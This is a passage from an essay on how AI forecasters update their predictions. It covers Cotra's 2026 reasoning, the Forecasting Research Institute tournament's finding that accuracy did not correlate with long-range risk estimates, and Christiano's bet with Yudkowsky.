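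Cotra faced the same question in August 2026, when her predictions for the year were coming true somewhat faster than she had expected. She had also forecast far more extreme milestones, such as the point at which firing all the humans would slow a leading AI company down by no more than 25%. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she didn't think she should "mechanically" raise her probabilities for these. The milestones that had arrived early were easy to specify, which made them easier than average for AI. Several people whose views she respects had also told her in January that her predictions were probably too bullish, so she had started out more bullish than a typical forecaster. She still thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was possible that year.

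Her caution is consistent with her earlier, much larger revision of her forecast for METR's time horizon, which she made after a new measurement of the time horizon itself. A result on one scale is strong evidence about the next result on that scale, but weaker evidence about an event that also depends on many other abilities and on what companies choose to do.

Another approach is to adopt the long-range views of the forecasters who have been most accurate. The tournament of 2022 was designed partly to find out whether this works. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and compared their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the 38 questions covered topics as varied as bioweapons and the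 price of hydrogen, so the finding doesn't rule out a link between long-range views and accuracy on AI questions alone.

Christiano's bet raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He first suggested that an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader called this far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote.

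The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and should provide some longer-range evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.
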